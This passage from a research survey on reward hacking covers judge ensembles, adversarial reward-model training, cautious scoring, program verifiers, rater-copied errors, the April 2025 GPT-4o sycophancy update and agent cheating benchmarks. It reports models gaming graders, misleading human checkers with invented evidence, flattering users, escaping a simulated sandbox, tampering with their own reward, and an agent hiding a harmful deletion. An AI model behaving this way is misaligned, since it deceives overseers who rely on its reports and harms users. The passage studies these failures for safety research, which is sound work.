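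| Molecules with simulations | Molecules the generator can make | Repeated rounds | Yes | Gains beyond the original data |
| Q-learning | A few actions per state | One maximum per update | Yes | Overestimates, partly corrected |
| Robot arm | Sequences of actions | A trained planner | After the first round | Mostly successful, then better |

The size of the search space is a poor predictor of whether a search will exploit the judge. Two actions are enough to bias a Q-value, and AlexNet was easier to fool when the search covered a smaller set of images. Yet Fort and Whitaker found good pictures when searching all possible images. It matters more whether the search finds exploits or good outputs first.

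Optimization strength is a better guide to reward hacking within a single case than across cases. Training FLUX.2 for longer on votes alone made its images worse, and a world model's errors have more time to build up over longer plans. Strength is hard to compare across cases because a round of random changes to pixels has no equivalent in Q-learning.

Fresh data helped in most cases that used it, but LeNet's 15 failed rounds show that it is not always enough. None of the successful cases relied only on a fixed judge and an unrestricted search. Some limited the search to outputs resembling real images or known molecules, and others added new evidence about quality, such as simulations, failed grasps or checklists. Limiting the search takes fewer resources, but it also rules out good outputs unlike anything in the data.

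Most of these successes were measured by another model or a simulator, which may also be exploitable. The Arena votes and the seven laboratory-tested compounds are stronger evidence because the final judgment came from people or chemical tests.

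## Tests of repairs: several judges, retrained judges and cautious scoring

Repairs can test the claim that search defeats any learned judge. If the claim is right, a repair should delay exploitation without ending it, as Karpathy expected when he said that every retrained judge would have its own exploits. Failed repairs support the claim more strongly than successful ones count against it, because a repaired judge may survive only because the search was too short.

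### Combining several judges

One repair is to train several judges and combine their scores, in the hope that if one judge scores an output too highly, the others will not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using an experiment modelled on Gao and colleagues'. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores.

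Suppose an honest answer gets 3.5 from every judge, while an exploit gets 3 from four judges and 9 from the fifth. The honest answer scores 3.5 under all three rules. The exploit scores higher on the mean (4.2), but lower on the minimum (3) and on the penalized mean (1.3 with λ = 0.5).

The team also ran the experiment with 25% of the gold judge's labels flipped, to imitate disagreement among human labelers. They used best-of-n with n up to 12,500. Using five judges instead of one raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined under the two cautious rules, but with noisy labels it eventually declined under the plain mean.

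In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single judge, preventing the decline required a penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced quality.

This experiment flipped labels at random, but people's mistakes often follow a pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human comparisons and got a less favourable result. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 judges per size. Judges of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out data, but two judges from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 outputs more than half the time, so the comparisons had left much of their behaviour undetermined.

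The team then compared single judges with groups of five on Reddit summaries, using a larger reward model to decide which summary was better. Best-of-n beat the starting policy on 90% of prompts when the five judges came from separate pretraining runs, on 87.3% when they shared one, and on 85.3% with a single judge. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell as training went on. This happened most with single judges and least with groups of separately pretrained judges.

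Even separately pretrained judges shared errors. After reinforcement learning against the average score of five judges, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. When the judges graded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between judges is useful for borderline outputs, but that judges can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs are far from the training data.

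### Why adding judges stops helping

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. Each error then has a part that all the judges share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging J judges shrinks only the separate parts:

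variance of the average error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J

If the errors were independent, averaging m judges would give a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation ρ of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

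Search then selects for whatever error remains. If the average error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner of a best-of-n search among K candidates has a score that overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. The table gives this limit in units of σ:

| Judges | Correlation | Effective number | Limit at K = 1,000 | Limit at K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
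| 1 | – | 1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

With ten correlated judges, the limit reaches 3.7 at about 285,000 candidates instead of 1,000. That is a large increase for best-of-n, but it adds less than 6 nats of KL divergence, and reinforcement learning often moves a policy much further than that. The formula also assumes that the distribution of errors stays the same as the search adapts to the judges, which may not hold in reinforcement learning. As with normal noise earlier, a growing overstatement does not mean that quality is falling.

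Afrin and Shihab prove that checking whether judges agree cannot detect errors they all share. Suppose judge j gives output y the score q(y) + eⱼ(y), where q is true quality and eⱼ is that judge's error. The scores would be the same if quality were instead q(y) + h(y) and every judge's error were eⱼ(y) − h(y), for some function h, so nothing computed from the scores can distinguish the two cases. For example, if every judge gives lists an extra point, lists may really be a point better or every judge may be biased by a point, and the judges would agree equally well either way.

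Only outside evidence about quality can show whether the judges share an error. A single stronger judge is not ideal, because its noise looks like an error shared by all the others. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve that problem in theory. But when the team compared two held-out judges, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Outside evidence is therefore less reliable on open-ended tasks, where developers most need learned judges.

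In one of the team's tests, four real judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because the test measured errors against a single held-out judge. Another test used 120 grade-school problems, each with 32 candidate answers from a small model. For 44 problems, at least one candidate was correct. Selecting answers by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for 12 problems, compared with 9 for the single judge that had done best on separate problems. Compared with the typical single judge, averaging five raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores did significantly better than the plain mean.

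### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

Adding judges leaves the training data unchanged. Another repair is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current outputs, so that the judge is trained on the kind of outputs it will grade next. Wolf and colleagues tested this by running three more rounds of training after their first ended in collapse. In each round, the gold judge labelled pairs of outputs from the latest policy, and the team trained a new judge and then trained a policy against it.

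The best method pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original state each round. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, and the gold score stayed positive even at divergences where it had collapsed in the first round. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth under every method tested.

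Pooling labels across rounds gives later judges more data, which would help even if the new outputs were no more informative than the old ones. But judges trained only on the newest labels, with no more data than in the first round, also avoided the collapse, so fresh labels help for reasons beyond their number.

Pooling also means each new judge takes more compute to train. The fourth judge learns from four times as much data as the first, and four rounds take as much judge training as training ten judges on one round of data each. Restarting the policy discards its earlier progress, but continuing from the previous policy was worse. Policies that had already overoptimized had lost much of the variety in their outputs, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the judge had improved.

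In their survey, Wang and colleagues at Fudan University are more pessimistic. They argue that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Wolf and colleagues' results do not show this pattern, but their labels came from a fixed gold judge that the policy could not influence. The prediction is more plausible when the new labels come from people or models that the policy has already learned to fool.

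### Attacking the judge before training

Developers can also look for exploits before the policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to attack a reward model. The attacker had to produce answers that the target judge scored above the starting policy's average. Among those, it earned

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the target judge's score, R₂ is a second judge's score, and λ is greater than 1. The attacker therefore learned to write answers that the target liked and the second judge strongly disliked.

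The team attacked three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human evaluators confirmed that the model had scored the worse answer higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation.

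For comparison, the team trained ordinary policies for three times the optimal number of steps. These policies' answers fooled the judges in only 18% to 24% of cases. In a related experiment with a gold judge, the overtrained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. All three judges had serious exploits, consistent with version (a) of the claim, but ordinary training led to them much less often than an attack designed to find them, so version (b) was much weaker in practice.

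Bukharin and colleagues then used the attacks to retrain judges. In each round they added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, in which they marked an ordinary answer as better than an adversarial one, and trained a new judge from scratch, with no new human labels. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the resulting judges kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual, although their best quality was only slightly higher.

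The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the trained policy worse, probably because the examples were too similar to one another.

Exploits of this kind clearly became harder to find, and much sooner than one would expect if there were infinitely many. But the attack can find only outputs on which the two judges disagree, so it misses any exploit that both overrate. Its failure after two rounds therefore does not show that the judge has no exploits left.

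Stronger adversarial training may bring diminishing returns. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained against adversarially trained judges stayed closer to their starting point and that an LLM judge preferred their answers. Increasing the training strength from medium to high did not significantly change the LLM judge's preferences.

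Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, left the reward model unchanged and trained an auditor to recognize exploits from its internal activations. An auditor trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others. A policy trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, although it had not been directly rewarded for this. If many exploits produce similar activations in a judge, a developer does not have to find them one at a time. However, the auditor is also a learned judge, and a policy might learn to fool it too.

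### Cautious scoring

A developer who cannot remove a judge's errors can still rely on the judge less where it is likely to be wrong. One way, used by Coste and colleagues, is to penalize answers on which judges disagree. However, Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two judges had a correlation of only −0.05 with the gold score on the starting policy's outputs, compared with −0.70 on the attacker's. A penalty for disagreement would therefore catch extreme exploits but mostly add noise to the scores of ordinary answers.

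Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, rely instead on how rarely the starting policy produces an output, because judges usually have the least data on rare outputs.

Rare outputs matter because a judge can be very wrong about them and still have a small average error. Let ε² be the judge's average squared error on the starting policy's outputs. Suppose all of it comes from one exploit, which has probability p and which the judge overrates by d. Then ε² = pd², so d = ε/√p. Best-of-n begins to find this exploit regularly when n is about 1/p, at which point d is about ε√n.

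If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a worthless answer that gets full marks could have a probability of 1 in 10,000. Best-of-10,000 would then sample it at least once on about 63% of prompts.

The paper proves a general version of this. Let π₀ be the starting policy and π* a good policy to compare with. Define C as the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over the outputs of π*, so that C is large if the starting policy rarely produces good answers. For large enough n, and ignoring constant factors, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most

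C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is a good answer, which reduces the first term, but it also gives the judge more chances to err, which increases the second. In the worst case, the shortfall grows like ε√n.

The proposed alternative gives each output the probability

π₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where r(y) is the score, β sets the degree of caution, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output's probability now rises in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. With β at 0.1, no output can become more than 11 times as likely as it was, so the 1-in-10,000 exploit stays at or below about 0.1% of outputs. Exponential reweighting with the same β could multiply its odds against a zero-scoring answer by 22,000. The program draws samples from the starting policy and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score. The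 shortfall is at most about

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

This expression does not contain n, so once there are enough samples to carry out the method properly, drawing more cannot push quality below a fixed floor, though quality may decline towards the floor if it starts above it. A stronger search therefore does not always ruin the result eventually. Because of the judge's errors, even the best choice of β still leaves a shortfall of about ε√C. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that no method with the same information can do much better in the worst case. The best β depends on ε and C, which developers do not know.

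They compared the cautious method with best-of-8,192 on three benchmarks, using four reward models as judges to choose among answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The cautious method helped most with the weakest judge. On grade-school math, best-of-8,192 with that judge lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest judge, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%.

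The cautious method had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, but many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the team had picked the best β for each comparison. Plain best-of-8,192 also beat a single sample in 10 of the 12, so most of these judges remained useful under a fairly strong search without any repair.

### Replacing the judge with a program

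For tasks with checkable answers, developers can avoid learned judges. The Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based rewards wherever rules could check the answer, and a learned reward model for the remaining questions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based rewards as resistant to manipulation.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because the team had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would take a lot of computing power and complicate training. Instead, programs checked mathematical answers and ran code against tests. R1-Zero trained with these rewards for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run lasted far longer than the hundred steps at which Karpathy expected training against an LLM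 judge to fail, but there was no matching run with a learned judge.

DeepSeek still used learned judges of helpfulness and harmlessness to train the finished R1 model. To try to limit length bias, the team gave the preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness data similar lengths. It also used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

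*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a checking program can also reward code that doesn't work if it runs only the visible tests or accepts printed output as proof of success. The paper proposes finding such defects before training by running the checking program on many unusual inputs.

Other gaps come from things the program was never meant to check. In a task from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), a model sees examples of trains and must find a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models listed the direction of each train instead, and the program accepted the list because every direction was correct. The team found this behaviour in GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which had been trained on program-checked rewards, but not in GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which had not. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the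 cause. Unlike most flaws in a learned judge, this one has an obvious fix, which is to test the rule on new trains.

Finding such gaps during training is harder. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training does not help detect wrong answers that the program accepted, so a developer has to audit some of the answers by other means. In simple simulated tasks, a correction based on such audits reduced exploitation and increased the share of correct answers.

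A program can also audit a learned judge. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes training runs for computer-use agents in which a learned judge supplied the reward and a program independently checked whether each task had succeeded. Over 75 steps, the success rate according to the judge rose more than the rate according to the program, by an average of 4.2 percentage points for one judge, 2.9 for another and 25.0 for a third. A policy can therefore exploit some judges much faster than others that do the same job.

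Some developers have instead used learned judges to cover the gaps in program checks. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes training in which a reward model or LLM judge also assesses whether the answer does what the user asked. The extra model takes more memory and computing power, and it again gives the policy a learned judge to exploit.

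## Observations of human raters and released models

Most of the experiments so far used a model or a program to stand in for true quality. Commercial developers also train reward models on people's choices, and people make mistakes, so even a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would overrate everything they overrate.

### Errors the judge copies and errors it adds

Let q be an output's true quality and r the judge's score. Let h be the score it would get from a judge that predicted the raters perfectly. With all three on the same scale, the judge's error splits into two parts:

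r − q = (h − q) + (r − h)

A learned judge copies errors from human raters and adds its own. For example, a flattering review of an essay might be worth 2 points when raters would give it 5 and the judge gives it 6. Three of the judge's four points of error would then come from the raters.

More comparisons from the same raters can reduce only the error a learned judge adds, not the error it copies from them. To reduce copied error, a developer has to find better raters, give them more time or tools, or check the answers in some other way. Gao and colleagues' experiments measured only added error, because the same gold judge supplied the labels and measured quality. Human win rates, such as InstructGPT's 85% against GPT-3, can hide copied error, because an answer that raters wrongly prefer counts as a win.

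### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Measuring copied error requires tasks that have known answers but are hard for people to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used programming problems and questions about long passages. They trained language models on each task, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an output was correct.

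People approved more of the models' outputs after training, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted (the false-positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 points on the programs. If half of a model's answers are wrong, a 24-point rise in this rate increases its approval rate by 12 points, even though no more answers are correct.

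The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests a busy person would write. A model can learn to do this without intending to deceive, since training reinforces whatever raters approve of.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, this reward did not improve the explanations, so people found them unconvincing and often chose "unsure". A developer who picked between the two kinds of model by human approval could therefore pick the worse one.

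Because of the time limit, these results are better evidence about hurried labelling than about careful review. The programming runs are also less direct evidence about learned judges, because their reward came from simple tests.

### Flattery and length

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy. They took about 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic, used a language model to label the answers for 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred.

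In a separate test, both human raters and the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Since the raters made this mistake, the reward model probably learned at least part of it from them. But models were already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters cannot be the only cause. In its summary on the *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic concludes only that human feedback "contributes to this behavior".

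Length bias is harder to attribute to one source. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined RLHF on three sets of comparisons and found that longer answers accounted for much of the rise in reward. Training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the usual improvement over the starting model. This raises doubts about the improvement from RLHF, although some of the extra length may have been useful.

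Training can turn a slight human preference into a habit that people find tiresome, even when the judge has copied that preference accurately. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, lists rose from about 8% of answers to about half, which multiplied the odds of a list by 11.5. In the exact solution to the penalized training problem, with a penalty strength of 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.24 points for answers with lists is enough to produce this rise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an advantage of that size means people prefer the answer with a list only 56% of the time.

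To tell whether a judge copied a mistaken preference from its human raters or added it, researchers can show new raters pairs of answers that differ only in the suspect feature. The judge copied the preference if the new raters favour the feature as strongly as it does, and added it otherwise.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to outputs mentioning goblins. Models trained with it learned to mention them. This may be an error that the reward model added to the raters' judgments. Raters probably did not want more goblins in general, but they may have liked playful answers that happened to mention them.

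### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and exposed a very large number of people to sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt two days later to limit the damage. On April 28 it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

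OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of each user. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

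A small example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while user feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, flattery scores higher once

0.5w > 0.3(1− w)

which happens when w exceeds 0.375. Below that weight, training favours candour, and a developer might see only the benefits of the new signal. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

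OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new model. No release test specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trials were a poor check on the new reward because both relied on what users liked at the time.

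The episode is a good example of copied error. It is weaker evidence that search can exploit any judge, because OpenAI changed the reward rather than just training longer against the old one. OpenAI said the old combination of rewards had kept this exploit under control.

### Flaws in Anthropic's training environments

Companies rarely describe exploits they catch before release, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) does. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. One reward was meant to encourage honesty, and the model kept gaming it by piling on disclaimers and caveats. The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

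The caveats illustrate how a model can find an exploit in ordinary training. An honest answer often admits uncertainty, so a grader can easily come to reward the admission itself. Every language model already writes caveats, so training can reinforce them. Anthropic does not say whether a learned judge supplied this reward, but a fixed program could hardly have graded honesty in open-ended answers.

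By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. An *environment* is a task, the tools the model may use, and the grading method. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. That figure also includes broken tasks and faulty settings, so it is not a rate of reward hacking. It could also undercount flawed environments, since Anthropic admits that its detection methods missed some and that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings.

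Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic then tested what would happen without these checks. They deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments, each with a flaw that a model had exploited in an earlier training run or that reviewers had found a model could exploit. Anthropic published a summary of the study in August 2026.

The resulting model pursued high scores even when that meant doing harm. In simulations, where another language model produced the results of its actions, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other computer systems. It also tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward it. The original model and several released Claude models behaved less badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

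Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, reports that the model did no worse than an ordinary Claude model on safety tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack, and it refused to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. But telling the model that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible could undo both refusals.

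This effect is narrower than the one Owain Evans and colleagues found in 2025, when a model they trained to write insecure code began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Astral Codex Ten tentatively suggests that a model may treat cheating as acceptable within a graded exercise, so the cheating doesn't lead it to behave badly elsewhere. That is little reassurance to a developer whose product works on tasks with automatic tests, because those tasks look graded.

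*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used artificial documents to teach models the preferences of a grader and of another authority, such as the user or developer, then measured whose preferences affected the models' behaviour more. Versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to reward hack responded more to the grader's preferences than the original versions did. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so learning to reward hack had apparently produced a general tendency to satisfy graders.

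OpenAI calls this tendency reward-seeking and reports that several leading models, without any special prompt, have reasoned during training about what a grader would reward. Such a model may search for exploits itself, in addition to the search that training performs.

Qi and colleagues' study cannot show how often ordinary training goes wrong, because they chose the environments for their flaws. It also does not isolate learned judges, since an environment would have qualified if a program's tests were flawed. The study does add evidence about version (c) of the claim: the harm from learning exploits can extend well beyond the tasks on which a model learned them.

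John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the type of grader affects what a model learns. Astral Codex Ten interprets him as saying that a model can hack an automated grader outright but can only flatter or coax a grader that applies a looser rubric. On this reading, models then treat people like the second kind of grader, so their misbehaviour towards users is subtler. The distinction fits GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's caveats, but it doesn't hold for all LLM judges, since some gave full marks to a single "{".

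### Gray Swan's test of released models

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI agents cheat. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

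| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

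The averages don't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5, and its developer could look for that specific fault. A model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario would also score 4%, but it would be unreliable everywhere. The estimates are imprecise too. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little, but a gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be noise.

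Even low rates of cheating can matter in heavy use. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. Suppose an agent meets 50 of them, each as tempting as the test scenarios, and its decisions are independent. The chance that it cheats at least once is about 33% at a rate of 0.8% and about 88% at a rate of 4.1%.

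### Whether low rates count against the claim

The low rates are evidence against a prediction that people sometimes draw from the claim, that heavy reinforcement learning must leave a model with a general habit of cheating. Developers train all the leading models this way, yet some seldom cheat in these scenarios. Rates have also fallen between versions from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

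Every leading model tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute attributes much of the variation among them to how developers trained the models, including their alignment training, and not just to capability.

But Gray Swan's scenarios do not measure whether a policy exploits the judge that trained it, which is the subject of version (b) of the claim. A model that had learned to pad its answers for a reward model could score 0% for cheating, because padding is not on the list. Gray Swan measures sycophancy separately, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rate on that test was 17.0%. Many of the scenarios also involve flawed scoring programs or forbidden shortcuts, which an agent can exploit whether or not a learned judge trained it.

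Gray Swan's figures also cannot show why a rate is low. The judges used in training may have been hard to exploit, which would count against the claim. Or the policy may have found exploits that the developer noticed and trained away, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview. That would support version (b) but also show that developers can control the harm.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or guessing the answer from nearby data. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. Rogero reports that models may also cheat more severely when they are stuck. Lyu and colleagues found that, during training, exploits increased sharply mainly on problems the policy usually failed. An agent that can do a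 task honestly has little to gain from a shortcut, so newer models may cheat less partly because they are better at the test tasks.

*CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking, found that measured rates depend on how researchers frame the task, what tools they allow, how the grader behaves and which software runs the agent. A single percentage therefore describes a model in one set of conditions, and rates from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

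### Exploits that nobody counts

Reviewers can count only the cheating they recognize. If 5% of a model's outputs contain an exploit and reviewers spot a fifth of those, the published rate will be 1%. If nobody has thought of a type of exploit, its published rate will be zero however common it is. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspection and LLM judges can be unreliable detectors. The benchmark plants exploits in computing tasks so that a program can tell when an agent uses one. This makes the count reliable, but only for the planted exploits.

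Asking models whether they cheated does not reliably reveal cheating. In experiments by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models did not consistently admit attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that human reviewers are least suited to finding exploits that training selected because they convince people.

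Faults in released models are even harder to trace to their source because outsiders usually do not know which judges a company used, how it weighted them, how long training lasted or how many runs it abandoned. When a released model flatters its users, the cause could be the raters, the reward model, the text the model first learned from, or a later change meant to make it friendlier. OpenAI could connect GPT-4o's behaviour to a new reward only because it had the training records, and even then its explanation was an early assessment.

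Selective reporting can make reward hacking look less or more common than it is. Companies catch some exploits before release, so released models show fewer than training produced. But companies mostly publish dramatic failures rather than uneventful runs, which can inflate estimates. A fair estimate would require developers to check a random sample of outputs from every run, using reviewers who are better informed than the people who supplied the training labels.
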